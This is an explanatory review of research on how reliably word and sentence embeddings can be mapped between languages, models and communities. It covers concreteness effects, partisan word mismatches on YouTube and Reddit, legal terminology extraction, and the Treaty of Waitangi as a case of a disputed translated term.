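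Lewis and colleagues repeated the test on 38,500 English essays written for the TOEFL language exam by learners from 35 language backgrounds. The essays were all in English, so nothing needed translating, and they answered the same 28 questions, so their topics differed little. The correlation was 0.78. Lewis and colleagues take this as evidence that people carry associations from their first language into their second.

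Both studies used English ratings for every language. This is probably harmless, since English ratings correlated at 0.83 on average with the ratings that speakers of other languages gave to the translations.

### Why the results differ

Lewis and colleagues mainly blame the choice of words. Their description of the earlier sample as hand-picked from 21 topics is not quite accurate, because Thompson and colleagues used nearly all of an existing word list, NorthEuraLex, and sorted it by topics from another dictionary project. The choice of words could still matter, because the list consists of basic vocabulary that many languages share, and most of its words fall in the more concrete groups. A sample with few abstract words is less likely to show how abstract words differ.

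The studies also differed in which word pairs they compared. Thompson and colleagues looked at each word's 100 nearest neighbours, while Lewis and colleagues considered about 50 million pairs, near and far. For the concreteness result, however, Lewis and colleagues used only the roughly 5 million pairs in which both words came from the same concreteness group. They therefore compared "justice" with other abstract words such as "theory", but not with "judge" or "prison", which are much more concrete. Their result describes how similarly two languages arrange abstract words relative to each other.

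A correlation like this also depends on how much the similarities between words vary. Suppose two languages share variation in these similarities with a standard deviation of s, and each language adds independent variation with a standard deviation of n. The correlation between the languages is then s²/(s² + n²). The most concrete words probably fall into clear groups such as animals, foods and tools, with high similarities within a group and low ones between groups. If s is 0.2 for these words and n is 0.1, the correlation is 0.8. If abstract words are all about equally similar to one another, s might be only 0.05, and the same n gives a correlation of 0.2. The correlation would then be four times as high for concrete words, even though the languages differ by the same amount on both kinds of word.

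Lewis and colleagues ran a control that makes sampling noise an unlikely cause. They mixed essays from all 35 backgrounds into corpora of the same size as before and found no effect of concreteness. The correlations between these corpora were all close to 1, which is surprisingly high for about 1,100 essays each. Concrete words were also rarer than abstract ones in the essays, so noise should have worked against the result. But this control can't rule out the effect of spread, because when n is close to zero, the formula gives a correlation near 1 whatever the spread.

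The correlation of 0.82 looks very strong partly because it comes from ten averages. If concreteness had a correlation of only 0.05 with the alignment of individual words, it would account for 0.25% of the variation. Averaging 1,000 independent words in each of the ten groups would raise that correlation to about 0.84, because averaging shrinks the random variation by a factor of about 32 but keeps the trend. This comparison is rough, since the study's group figures aren't simple averages of word scores. With only ten data points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 is also wide, running from about 0.4 to 0.96.

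If Thompson and colleagues used a simple regression over about 1,000 concepts, their result implies a correlation on the same scale of about −0.03 for individual words, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.03. The two studies may therefore disagree much less than they seem to from "no relationship" and "0.82".

Lewis and colleagues also repeated the earlier analysis and found "a small negative relationship between concreteness and semantic alignment". Taken literally, this means concrete words aligned slightly worse, the opposite of their main result. But they add that the relationship grew when they used their own words and comparisons, so "negative" may be a slip, or they may have scored abstractness instead. Their supplement compares the two samples of words but gives no figure for the repeated analysis.

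Concrete words probably have a slight advantage in comparisons covering a wide range of vocabulary. But top-1 accuracy depends on a word's closest rivals, and the 100-neighbour score, which comes closer to measuring this, showed no advantage for concrete words, at least among basic vocabulary. Lewis and colleagues report that concreteness explains less than a word's position in the space. Distances within a topic, such as astronomy, were more similar across languages than distances between astronomy and religion.

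### Two English corpora agree only moderately

These scores need a baseline because even two sets of vectors for the same language wouldn't score 1 if they were trained on different text. Thompson and colleagues calculated the alignment between two sets of English vectors trained on different corpora. The average was 0.53. "Thirty" scored 0.98, and "rustle" scored 0.

The cross-language scores look better beside the English-to-English scores. The 0.37 for "dog" is about 70% of what an average English word scores against itself. But the English-to-English scores vary so much that their average is a poor standard for any one word. The 0.12 for "feather" could mean that languages use the word differently, or that its vector is as unreliable as the one for "rustle". Telling these explanations apart would require each word's English-to-English score.

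The baseline also applies directly to two models in the same language. Different training text alone considerably rearranged the neighbours of an ordinary English word, even without translation between languages.

### Grammar, frequency and multiple senses

Part of speech accounted for 16% of the variation in alignment scores. Numerals and question words such as "who" aligned best, while verbs, conjunctions and prepositions aligned worst. Prepositions rarely have a single counterpart in another language, which may explain their low scores.

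Lewis and colleagues found that grammatical words were more similar than content words across their learners' essays. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other study, which compared "in" with its supposed translations, because the learners all wrote in English and used the same "in" and "on".

Results from a current translation model resemble those from the Wikipedia vectors for some categories but not others. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) measured how closely the model NLLB-200 places translations of 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. Words for people scored 0.77, nature 0.72 and animals 0.60. Verbs scored 0.54, and pronouns and words like "this" scored lowest, at 0.45. The study concludes that concrete nouns converge more than abstract or grammatical words. Its list contains basic vocabulary, so it doesn't test words like "justice". NLLB-200 also learned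 all the languages together, so its results are weaker evidence about models trained separately.

Alignment also tended to be lower for words whose frequency differed more from that of their translations, with a correlation of −0.20. This fits the prediction that words common in one corpus and rare in the other are hard to translate, but the difference in frequency accounted for only 4% of the variation in alignment. The difference in how many closely related words surround a word and its translation had a correlation of −0.13 with alignment. Topic, part of speech and these two differences together explained 30% of the variation.

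Words with multiple meanings also align less well, even if they would otherwise be easy to align. Hungarian *hét*, for example, means both "seven" and "week". Words for "one" and "two" aligned less well than those for other small numbers, probably because many languages also use them grammatically, for example as an indefinite article.

Words with the same dictionary meaning can have different connotations. "Impressed" is clearly positive in English, but Italians rate *impressionato* more negatively. The pair would still count as correct in an ordinary dictionary test.

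Some misalignment follows known differences between societies, so it isn't all random noise. Thompson and colleagues used records of 92 cultural traits and found that languages aligned better when their speakers had more similar customs. Geography, language history and culture together explained 36% of the variation in alignment between language pairs. The main findings also held with vectors trained on film and television subtitles, which makes it less likely that they arose only because Wikipedias in neighbouring countries cover similar topics.

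*Quantifying Semantic Alignment Across Languages* (2018), an earlier study by the same three researchers, shows how much the scoring rule matters. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan counted only neighbours that were among the nearest 40 in both languages. "Friday" and *vendredi* scored 0.94, and "worker" and *ouvrier* scored 0.5, although the rule left out about half of the neighbours of "worker" because they were close in only one language. Time, quantity and kinship words again ranked highest, and social and political words ranked near the bottom.

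### Agreement depends on the reference words

In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the scoring rule more systematically. They used fastText vectors for about 1,000 concepts in 53 languages and described each concept by its similarities to a set of reference words. Then they changed the reference words and measured how well the languages agreed.

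One set covered 13 kinds of experience that brain research has linked to word meaning, including colour, sound, touch, time, number and emotion. Each kind had several reference words, and the researchers averaged each word's similarities to them, so "rose" would get one number for colour, one for smell and so on. The researchers reported agreement as average Fisher's z, a transformed correlation, so the table also gives the equivalent ordinary correlation for each figure.

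| Reference words | Agreement (Fisher's z) | As a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 kinds of experience | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| All other concepts on the list | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 100 common descriptive words, such as "red" | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| The 100 nearest neighbours | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The same vectors therefore give quite different estimates of how well languages agree. Averaging over several reference words removes some noise, and Fu and colleagues tested whether this could explain the first row. They sorted 100 random words into 13 groups and averaged in the same way, 10,000 times. Only about one in 200 of the random versions did as well.

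The last row seems to clash with the finding by Lewis and colleagues that languages agree best on words that are close together, probably because the two studies defined distant words differently. Lewis and colleagues compared pairs within topics with pairs across topics, whereas Fu and colleagues compared near neighbours with all words, near and far. A set that contains both near and far words has a wide spread of similarities, which raises the correlation. For example, most languages agree that "rose" is closer to "flower" than to "hammer", but they agree less on whether it is closer to "flower" or "leaf".

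Higher agreement isn't necessarily better for translation, because broad reference words hardly separate "escrow" from "deposit". The nearest neighbours give the lowest agreement, but a translation map has to distinguish them.

People agreed much more in a related test, in which Fu and colleagues asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 basic words on the same 13 kinds of experience. A pattern common to all participants accounted for 66% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between languages accounted for only 4%. However, the ratings measure something different from word vectors, and one would expect people to agree on basic words such as "sun" and "hand".

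The text-based profiles agreed better between languages with similar climates, even after controlling for culture, geography and language history. It is hard to say which of these factors causes the differences, because they overlap heavily and the unique effect of culture was significant with one set of vectors but not with another.

### Text models and image models

If concrete words owe their advantage to a shared physical world, a model trained only on text should partly match a model trained only on images. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) tested this with 14 image models and 14 language models, including BERT, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2. They averaged each concept's image vector over many pictures and each word's vector over Wikipedia sentences containing it. They then fitted a Procrustes map on known pairs and looked for the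 right name among 79,059 candidates.

With the best pair of models, the right name was among the 100 nearest candidates for 64% of concepts, compared with 0.15% for random guessing. It was among the nearest ten for about a third of concepts and came first for about one in twenty. Larger language models did better. The 100 nearest words typically formed a broad class, so the words nearest a picture of a carabiner were for wrenches, screwdrivers and other hardware.

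Names with more meanings were harder to match. With the image model ResNet152 and the language model OPT-30B, the right name was in the top 100 for 57.2% of names with one meaning but 25.4% of names with four or more. Concepts whose pictures varied a lot were also harder to match, as were words whose vectors varied a lot from sentence to sentence.

Rare names did better than common ones, the reverse of the dictionary results. The table gives the share of names in the top 100 when mapping from ResNet152.

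| Frequency rank of the name | BERT-large | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 13B | OPT-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 25.0% | 22.1% | 21.6% | 24.7% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 44.8% | 50.4% | 52.3% | 56.1% |
| Beyond 100,000 | 43.3% | 48.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |

The rare names in this test are unusual because they all refer to things that people photograph and label. They also tend to have fewer senses than common names, which may account for most of their advantage. The columns also fit an explanation based on noise, because BERT and GPT-2 did slightly worse on the rarest names than on the middle group, and only the two largest models, which also learned from more text, did better on the rarest names.

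*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 comparison in which Alessandro Lenci and colleagues found a similar pattern. Different language models agreed less on very frequent words than on words of medium or low frequency.

The mapping from images to words also depended on the kinds of words in the seed pairs. Li and colleagues fitted a map on 1,337 nouns and tested it on adjectives and verbs, with 1,690 candidates. Using ResNet152 and OPT-30B, they found the right adjective in the top ten 22.9% of the time and the right verb 13.8% of the time. The right word ranked first for 0.6% of adjectives and no verbs. When they used the same number of seed pairs but mixed nouns, adjectives and verbs, the right word was in the top ten 51.7% of the time. However, about four-fifths of the mixed test words were probably nouns, so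 the choice of seed pairs explains only part of the difference.

Methods that fit a map between images and text without seed pairs failed entirely. They could recover when Li and colleagues started them near the right answer, which suggests that they failed at finding the matching pairs. The test requires at least 22 pictures of each concept, so it leaves open whether any rotation could match words like "justice".

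### Matching people's judgements

Research on abstract words often measures how closely one model matches a group of people. Those results can't simply be carried over to embedding translation, which depends on how closely two models match each other. A map between two models works if both place "justice" in the same way, even if no human would place it there.

Iaia and colleagues measured how closely five German language models match human judgements of similarity. They chose 40 nouns and asked 40 people to pick the word least like the other two in groups of three, such as *Körper* ("body"), *Gesicht* ("face") and *Figur* ("figure"). Together the participants judged all 9,880 possible groups. Each pair of words appeared with 38 different third words, and the pair's similarity was the share of those groups in which people picked the third word. The researchers then correlated these similarities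 with the models' own.

The correlations were 0.53 for word2vec, 0.51 for fastText, 0.37 and 0.24 for two versions of BERT, and 0.14 for GPT-2. The older word vectors, word2vec and fastText, probably did best because the test used single words without context. For BERT and GPT-2, the test used the vectors they store before processing a sentence, so the results don't reflect how these models perform when given a full sentence.

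Next they estimated how each number in a word's vector changes with concreteness, subtracted the predicted part and compared the models with people again. The correlations fell by an average of 20.6%. Removing the effect of word frequency, length or spelling similarity lowered them by less than 8%.

Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Almost four-fifths of the correlation remained without concreteness, so people and models must agree about something else as well. The researchers also chose words that varied widely in concreteness but were similar in other ways, which makes concreteness more important than it would be in a random sample. The experiment shows that models and people both separate abstract nouns from concrete ones, but not that they agree better about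 the concrete ones.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an early version of Xu and colleagues' 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared models with human ratings of words. Models trained on language alone matched people well on abstract features such as emotion, but noticeably less well on features that depend on the senses or movement. The study suggests that even some sensory information might make models more human-like.

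A text-only model may contain less information than people have about what a feather feels like. But if two models both lack this information, its absence won't make their vectors for "feather" differ. It would mainly affect translation between a text-only model and one that also learned from images.

### Models agree with one another more than with people

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for treating the two kinds of agreement separately. It tested 21 language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a task that psychologists had used with people. Each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social matters, and word associations.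 For "art", a painting would count as sensory, awe as a feeling and creativity as a word association.

For each category, the researchers calculated how strongly a model's answers correlated with people's across the nouns. The best model's average correlation was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer feelings and internal states. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people. A second experiment with different words gave nearly the same result, 0.37 for the best model and 0.92 for people.

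The models were much more similar to one another than to people, even when they came from different companies. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that overlapping training text and similar later training may explain this. Models without the later training were moderately closer to people, which supports a role for that training.

The gap depends heavily on the task. When the researchers asked the same models to rate words on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated human limit of 0.87. Larger models did better on this task. On the 93 words common to both tasks, models reached 78% of the human limit for ratings but only 32% for freely chosen properties. The models evidently encode much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when choosing properties freely.

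The human limits are high partly because they come from comparing group averages. Two individuals would agree less about "justice" than two groups do, so a model's low score doesn't mean that any two people would understand each other far better. The four categories are also broad, so two models could both produce mostly word associations for "justice" even if one places it closer to "fairness" and the other closer to "punishment".

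The recent paper *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* gives more direct evidence that models agree. It compared models trained separately on single languages and found that one rotation was enough to align a pair of them, without a more flexible map. The same rotation carried factual content from one model to the other. Alignment was stronger between closely related languages and held for models from different research groups. These tests used whole sentences, where context can settle what an abstract word means, so they don't show how well the rotation would place "justice" by itself.

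If two agents compare their vectors for "a fair share", the vectors could match more easily because the agents' models have similar tendencies. The agents might then agree that they mean the same thing and both overlook what the people they represent associate with fairness.

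## Political, legal and technical terms on which agreements turn

When people fall out over an agreement, they usually argue about a few of its words, such as "reasonable", "harm" or "fair". That suggests a pessimistic argument about embedding translation:

1. Agreements turn on terms that are rare, abstract and used differently by different communities.
2. Embedding translation is least reliable on terms like these.
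3. So it is least reliable where an agreement most depends on it.

The second premise is well supported for rare words and mismatched corpora, but studies of concreteness conflict. The first premise needs more checking, because it assumes that three properties occur together, and often they don't. For example, "estoppel" is rare, but almost everyone who uses it is a lawyer, while "fair" is very common and people constantly disagree about it.

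### Everyday ratings and legal meanings

Marc Brysbaert and colleagues published a widely used set of English concreteness ratings in 2014, on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). *concreteness ratings*, a copy in Hugging Face's online dataset library, also gives each word's count in about 51 million words of film and television subtitles. The table shows eight words that could matter in a contract, law or treaty, with "orange" and "wooden" for contrast.

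| Word | Concreteness | Count in subtitles | Possible role in an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | 4.93 | 6,363 | "human rights" |
| liquid | 4.72 | 395 | assets that are easy to sell for cash |
| concrete | 4.59 | 379 | "concrete measures" |
| vertebrate | 4.38 | 7 | animals that a welfare law protects |
| joint | 4.37 | 1,405 | liability that several parties share |
| frozen | 4.34 | 782 | assets that nobody may move |
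| pharmaceutics | 3.77 | 0 | the subject of a supply contract |
| untruthfulness | 1.73 | 0 | a breach of good faith |
| orange | 4.66 | 1,138 | (contrast) |
| wooden | 4.61 | 367 | (contrast) |

"Liquid" is rated slightly more concrete than "orange", presumably because people who see the word by itself think of water rather than assets. "Joint" is more common than "orange", but few of its 1,405 occurrences can be about liability. For words like these, the published figures describe the everyday sense, and the legal sense is rarer and more abstract.

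The terms central to the argument, such as "sovereignty", "consent", "good faith" and "proportionate", refer to nothing that anyone can see or touch, so they belong near the abstract end of the scale. Some, such as "sovereignty" and "proportionate", seldom come up in conversation, but "consent", "harm" and "reasonable" are ordinary words.

The ratings also have gaps in legal vocabulary. They leave out words that fewer than 85% of the raters knew, probably including "estoppel". They cover about 37,000 single words but fewer than 3,000 two-word expressions, so most multiword legal terms have no rating. Averaging the ratings of "good" and "faith" would not substitute for a rating of "good faith".

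It is easier to defend the weaker premise that agreements depend on terms with at least one of the three properties. But the argument then works only for properties that make translation unreliable by themselves, as rarity often does. Difference in use is potentially worse, because more text doesn't remove it. Two studies looked for such differences among people who share a language.

### News audiences as speakers of two languages

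KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *We Don't Speak the Same Language*, treated the audiences of American news channels as if each spoke its own language. They collected 86.6 million comments and replies on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News, MSNBC and One America News Network (OANN), a smaller conservative channel, but their main results use only the top-level comments.

They cut the collections to equal size and trained 100-dimensional fastText vectors on each. As seed pairs, they used stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of", each paired with itself, because these should be politically neutral. The list has fewer than 200 words, but a rotation in 100 dimensions needs only about 100 pairs. They then mapped 5,000 frequent words from one channel's space into another's, chose each word's translation from 10,000 candidates, and counted how many words were translated as themselves.

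| From CNN to | Larger collections | Collections cut to OANN's size |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC | 94.2% | 62.0% |
| Fox News | 90.2% | 61.1% |
| OANN | not tested | 42.2% |

With the larger collections, about one word in ten did not translate to itself between CNN and Fox. CNN's "democrats" translated to Fox's "republicans", "solar" to "fossil", "socialist" to "capitalist" and "allegations" to "accusations". When the team mapped three-word phrases, "black lives matter" translated to "all lives matter". From Fox to OANN, "mask" translated to "muzzle".

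The right-hand column suggests that the mismatch rate depends heavily on the amount of text. With the smaller collections, mismatches between CNN and Fox rose from 9.8% of words to 38.9%, although the commenters were using words in the same way. The two tests didn't use exactly the same word list, but roughly three-quarters of the mismatches in the smaller collections probably come from sampling noise. The noise also nearly hid the political difference. CNN was four points closer to MSNBC than to Fox with the larger collections, but less than one point closer with the smaller ones.

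In the smaller test, OANN had as much text as the others, but only 42.2% of CNN's words and 52.7% of Fox's translated to themselves in OANN's embedding space.

The order of the channels is uncertain. CNN was slightly closer to Fox than to MSNBC in the 2018 comments, and again in 2020 when KhudaBukhsh and colleagues assigned each user to a single channel (84.3% for Fox, 82.0% for MSNBC). They suggest that this method splits liberal commenters between two channels. In both cases, Fox and MSNBC were still the furthest apart of the three larger channels.

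### When a mismatch is an error

Commenters on both channels use "democrats" as the name of the same party but differ in their attitude to it. Some CNN commenters called Republicans traitors in almost the same words that Fox commenters used about Democrats, so one party's name on CNN appears in nearly the same contexts as the other party's name on Fox. The map correctly reflects these attitudes but gets the party wrong. An agent that relied on the translation would name the wrong party in the agreement.

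Rival parties appear in similar sentences in any political text, so their names have similar embeddings, and a difference in attitude between the corpora is enough to swap them. Noise can also swap them for the same reason. The mirrored comments make a real difference in use a better explanation than noise here, but the mistranslation alone wouldn't show which was responsible.

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues also examined 100 randomly chosen mismatched pairs. They classed 23 as near-synonyms and three as spelling errors, so about a quarter of the mismatches reveal little or no disagreement. Comparing two random halves of CNN's own comments would give a better idea of how many of the others are noise.

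The opposite mistake, in which a word translates to itself even though two communities apply it differently, is harder to notice. "Reasonable notice" probably has much the same neighbours in landlords' letters as in tenants', even if landlords mean two weeks and tenants mean two months, so the nearest-neighbour test would not reveal the difference. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues tried a second measure that also considers each word's neighbours, and found a similarity of only 37.9% between CNN and Fox (41.5% between CNN and MSNBC). Many words that translate to themselves therefore seem to have partly different neighbours, though noise also lowers this measure.

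### Husbands and wives on Reddit

In *Aligning Multidimensional Worldviews and Discovering Ideological Differences*, Milbauer, Mathew and Evans (2021) applied the idea to more than a billion comments from 32 large Reddit communities. They trained 100-dimensional word vectors for each community in each year from 2016 to 2019, with a vocabulary of up to 30,000 words. Their preferred method maps every community's vectors to a shared space based on the largest community, r/AskReddit, which avoids fitting a separate map for each of the 496 possible pairs.

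With 5,000 frequent words as seed pairs, this method matched 69.8% of the words with themselves in 2016, and the right word was among the ten nearest for 87.2%. The vocabulary was much larger than the 5,000 frequent words in the YouTube test, so one would expect rarer words to lower the scores. Milbauer and colleagues likewise expected mismatched words to be either infrequent, and so have poor vectors, or polarised in meaning.

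Top-1 accuracy fell each year, to 65.1% in 2019, although the amount of text grew. Milbauer and colleagues take this as a sign that the communities were using words increasingly differently. New names and passing topics could also lower accuracy.

The examples below come from two pairs of communities. One pair is r/politics, which leans liberal, and r/the_donald, whose members supported Donald Trump. The other is r/askwomen and r/askmen.

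| From | To | Word | Nearest match | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | r/the_donald | democrat | republican | 0.86 |
| r/politics | r/the_donald | socialized medicine | universal healthcare | 0.80 |
| r/the_donald | r/politics | prolife | prochoice | 0.84 |
| r/the_donald | r/politics | pocahontas | elizabeth warren | 0.67 |
| r/askwomen | r/askmen | husband | wife | 0.75 |

"Pocahontas" was Trump's nickname for Senator Elizabeth Warren, so that match identifies the right person. Yet it has the lowest cosine in the table, and the match that names the wrong party has the highest. We therefore can't use the cosine here to tell which matches are safe to use in an agreement.

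The last row is the strongest evidence against treating mismatches as disagreements. Women and men on Reddit presumably agree about what a husband is, but women write about "my husband" in the contexts where men write about "my wife", so the map matches the two words as terms for the writer's spouse. The map would therefore turn a promise by the husband into a promise by the wife.

Milbauer and colleagues also tested how well mismatches identify political words by ranking the mismatched pairs from r/politics and r/the_donald and measuring how near the top the political pairs came. A score of 1 would mean that every political pair ranked above every other pair. Their method scored 0.33, and the method of KhudaBukhsh and colleagues scored 0.31. A list of mismatches is therefore a rough first guide to disputed terms, because many of its entries have nothing to do with politics.

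The first premise still had some support, since political communities on Reddit discussed similar topics but their words about economics mismatched strongly. *Roll in the Tanks! Measuring Left-wing Extremism on Reddit at Scale* (2023) used the method within the far left, to look for words with polarised meanings among different communities.

### Legal and medical dictionaries

Dictionary induction on specialised text tests technical vocabulary more directly. Ding, Cao and colleagues translated medical, legal and financial words between English and Chinese in *Cross-Domain Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Pretrained Language Models* (2025). The table gives top-1 accuracy for VecMap, the rotation method based on self-learning, and for their own method.

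| Method and direction | Wikipedia | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VecMap, no seeds, English to Chinese | 32.4% | 27.5% | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| VecMap, no seeds, Chinese to English | 41.9% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 23.6% |
| VecMap, general seeds, English to Chinese | – | 22.9% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| VecMap, general seeds, Chinese to English | – | 13.5% | 11.1% | 13.1% |
| New method, English to Chinese | – | 30.7% | 29.7% | 33.7% |
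| New method, Chinese to English | – | 24.1% | 22.8% | 26.2% |

Accuracy was lower in every specialised field than on Wikipedia. It was lowest in law, partly because of the scoring method. These VecMap figures use CSLS, the correction for hubs, which usually helps. But English-to-Chinese accuracy in law was 13.3% with CSLS and 24.4% with plain cosine similarity, about the same as for medicine.

The seed pairs came from a general dictionary, and they lowered VecMap's accuracy in five of the six specialised tests, or in three with plain cosine. Ding and colleagues conclude that general seeds can harm a map for specialised words, which is another reason to fit a map for contracts on contracts. General seeds helped the 2017 adversarial procedure, however. From English to Chinese, it failed to match words without them, scoring zero in all three fields, and scored 12% to 20% with them.

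Most of the improvement in the last two rows comes from context. An earlier method added vectors from a multilingual language model, averaged over up to ten sentences containing each word, and reached 28.7% on law from English to Chinese. Ding and colleagues built on this method by training the language model on sentences with some words swapped for their translations, which added less than one point on average.

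These figures may be weak evidence about legal terms. Ding and colleagues chose the 800 test pairs for each direction by frequency in the specialised text, so a legal list can contain many ordinary words. They took the correct translations from a vote among five online translation services. If most of the services gave the everyday translation of "consideration" (careful thought) instead of the contractual one (what each party gives in exchange), the test would mark the legal translation wrong. The specialised corpora were also small. The English legal corpus had about 21 million words, compared with 2.9 billion for the English Wikipedia.

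Vàzquez, Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver (2026), in *A Comparative Study in Corpus Linguistics applied to Automatic Terminology Extraction*, used real terms from a glossary of legislation and administrative law. About 850 of these appeared in the text for each language pair. The researchers trained vectors on a million segments of official text per language and joined each multiword term into a single token, so that "interest rate" became "interest_rate" and got its own vector.

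Vàzquez and colleagues already knew which terms they wanted to translate, but a program that looks for Spanish translations has to guess which Spanish phrases are terms. When they gave the program the correct Spanish phrases, the right translation was among its first ten candidates for about 90% of Catalan terms that occurred at least ten times. When the program had to find the phrases itself, precision fell sharply. English-to-Spanish results were lower still, and the researchers consider them useful as suggestions for a human terminologist but not for automatic use.

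The map was evidently poor at searching a whole vocabulary but much better at choosing from a short list. A separate program first collected possible translations from pairs of translated sentences, and the mapped vectors then reordered them. The share of terms with the correct translation in first place rose by 19 points when translating from English and 32 points when translating from Catalan.

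Other work on terminology also gets its best results by combining maps with other evidence. In *Word-embedding based bilingual terminology alignment*, Repar, Martinc and colleagues (2021) added mapped vectors to a system that used dictionaries and similar spellings. The combined system reached 96% precision but missed many correct pairs. In *Supervised Feature-based Classification Approach to Bilingual Lexicon Induction from Specialised Comparable Corpora*, Rigouts Terryn (2023) notes that embedding-based methods still handle multiword terms poorly.

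In an experiment on equivalent terms in international treaties, vectors trained on large general collections did far worse on legal terms than vectors trained on specialised text, but better on general and semi-technical words. Treaties contain all three kinds of word, so no single training corpus was best for a whole treaty. The experiment also raised a more basic doubt about the method, because two treaty terms are equivalent when they name the same legal concept, and nothing guarantees that the surrounding words will be similar in both languages.

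### Sovereignty and kāwanatanga

The Treaty of Waitangi is an example from human translation of how much one term can matter. The British Crown and Māori chiefs made the agreement in New Zealand in 1840, with one text in English and one in Māori. At the first signing, at Waitangi on 6 February, the chiefs signed only the Māori text. A small number of chiefs signed the English text later, elsewhere. In the English text, the chiefs gave the Crown "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". The Māori text uses *kāwanatanga*, literally "governorship", which joins a transliteration of "governor" to an ending like the English "-ship".

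The Māori text also assured the chiefs of *tino rangatiratanga*, or "unqualified chieftainship", while the English text promised them undisturbed possession of their lands. Some translators render *tino rangatiratanga* as "absolute sovereignty". On that reading, the chiefs kept under the Māori text much of what they gave up under the English one.

*Kāwanatanga* had all the properties in the first premise. It was a new word, first used in a declaration of 1835, and Māori knew it mostly from the Bible. It was also abstract, describing a kind of central authority that the chiefs had not lived under. The British meant something different by it. The dispute continues. In April 2025, New Zealand's parliament voted 112 to 11 against a bill that would have defined the treaty's principles.

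One treaty isn't enough to tell how often this happens or whether a map between vectors would have done worse than the translators. They might even have noticed the problem from a good map, if it had put "sovereignty" nearer to *rangatiratanga*. But building that map would have required far more Māori text about government than existed in 1840.

### Legal terms are common in legal text

Defenders of embedding translation can answer that "escrow" is rare in general text but common in contracts, so a model trained on many contracts has had many examples of it.

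This reply is strong for the largest models. The rarest words in White and Arase's tests occur about once in 14 million words, so each would appear some 70,000 times in a trillion-word training corpus, which should leave little sampling noise. The reply is weaker for small text encoders. BERT, the backbone of several encoders that Jha and colleagues tested, was trained on about 3.3 billion words, in which such a word would appear roughly 240 times. White and Arase's much larger models still did worse on rare words in some kinds of sentence, so frequent appearances in training don't remove every difficulty.

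Hazem and Morin suggested in 2018 that the mixed results for technical terms were partly due to a lack of large specialised corpora. Legal writers also sometimes use several terms for one idea. Reimerink and León-Araúz studied the names of environmental law principles in European Union texts and found surprisingly many variants in both English and Spanish, with only a slight trend towards standard names. If a principle occurs 120 times under six equally common names, each name occurs 20 times. Under the square-root law, each name's vector is about 2.4 times as noisy as one based on all 120 occurrences.

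### Contracts define their terms

A contract can replace a word's ordinary meaning with its own definition. This works well when the definition specifies something countable. If the contract defines "promptly" as "within five working days", it no longer matters how either model learned to use the word.

Other definitions rely on a word that is itself unclear. A contract might define confidential information as anything a reasonable person would keep private, and the parties would then argue about "reasonable". Vectors built from a definition have the same limit. Parties also leave some terms, such as "good faith", undefined on purpose, because they would not have signed if they had needed to settle what those terms require.

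A text encoder that receives only clause 14 produces the same vector regardless of how clause 1 defines the terms. To benefit from the definitions, the agents have to embed them together with the clause.

### Some abstract words align well

Words for numbers, time and family are abstract, or at least hard to point at, but they had some of the highest semantic alignment scores across languages. Contracts use many of these words, and terms like "thirty days" and "next of kin" may therefore translate more accurately than "a fair share".

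But a map with a high score can still pick the wrong word from a group of similar ones, as the confusion of "husband" with "wife" shows. Legal vocabulary has tight groups too, such as "plaintiff" and "defendant" or "lender" and "borrower". A map could place a group correctly and still swap two of its words, and swapping "lender" and "borrower" in a contract would reverse who owes the money.

### Whole clauses carry more context

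Agents would normally compare clauses rather than single words. A text encoder given the whole phrase "liquid assets" is unlikely to place it near water. Ding and colleagues found that, in the legal domain, adding vectors from sentences more than doubled VecMap's accuracy from English to Chinese, which supports comparing longer text.

Context helps settle which sense of a word is meant, but it also gives competing versions of a clause similar embeddings. Suppose two versions, one with "escrow" and one with "deposit", have a cosine similarity of 0.995 in the target space. If the vectors have length 1, they are 0.1 apart. Suppose also that a mapped clause has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with its correct match, the average that vec2vec reached on Wikipedia text between encoders with different backbones. The mapped clause is then about 0.62 from that match, roughly six times the distance between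 the two versions.

Translation can still choose the right version despite this error. If the error spreads evenly over 768 dimensions, it is about 0.022 in each, and the formula for a single rival gives a 1% chance of choosing the wrong version. That chance rises to 16% if the two versions have a cosine of 0.999.

The danger is an error that is spread unevenly. A shift of just 0.05 from "escrow" towards "deposit", less than a tenth of the total error, would put the mapped clause halfway between the two versions. Such a shift is plausible if one model learned to treat the two words as near-synonyms, or if the map was fitted on text that rarely contains either. Vec2vec's poor results on medical records suggest that errors on specialised text can be much worse than the calculation for an evenly spread error implies.

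Measuring this would require pairs of clauses that differ only in a disputed term, embedded by two current encoders and compared through a map. No such test appears to have been published for contracts or treaties.
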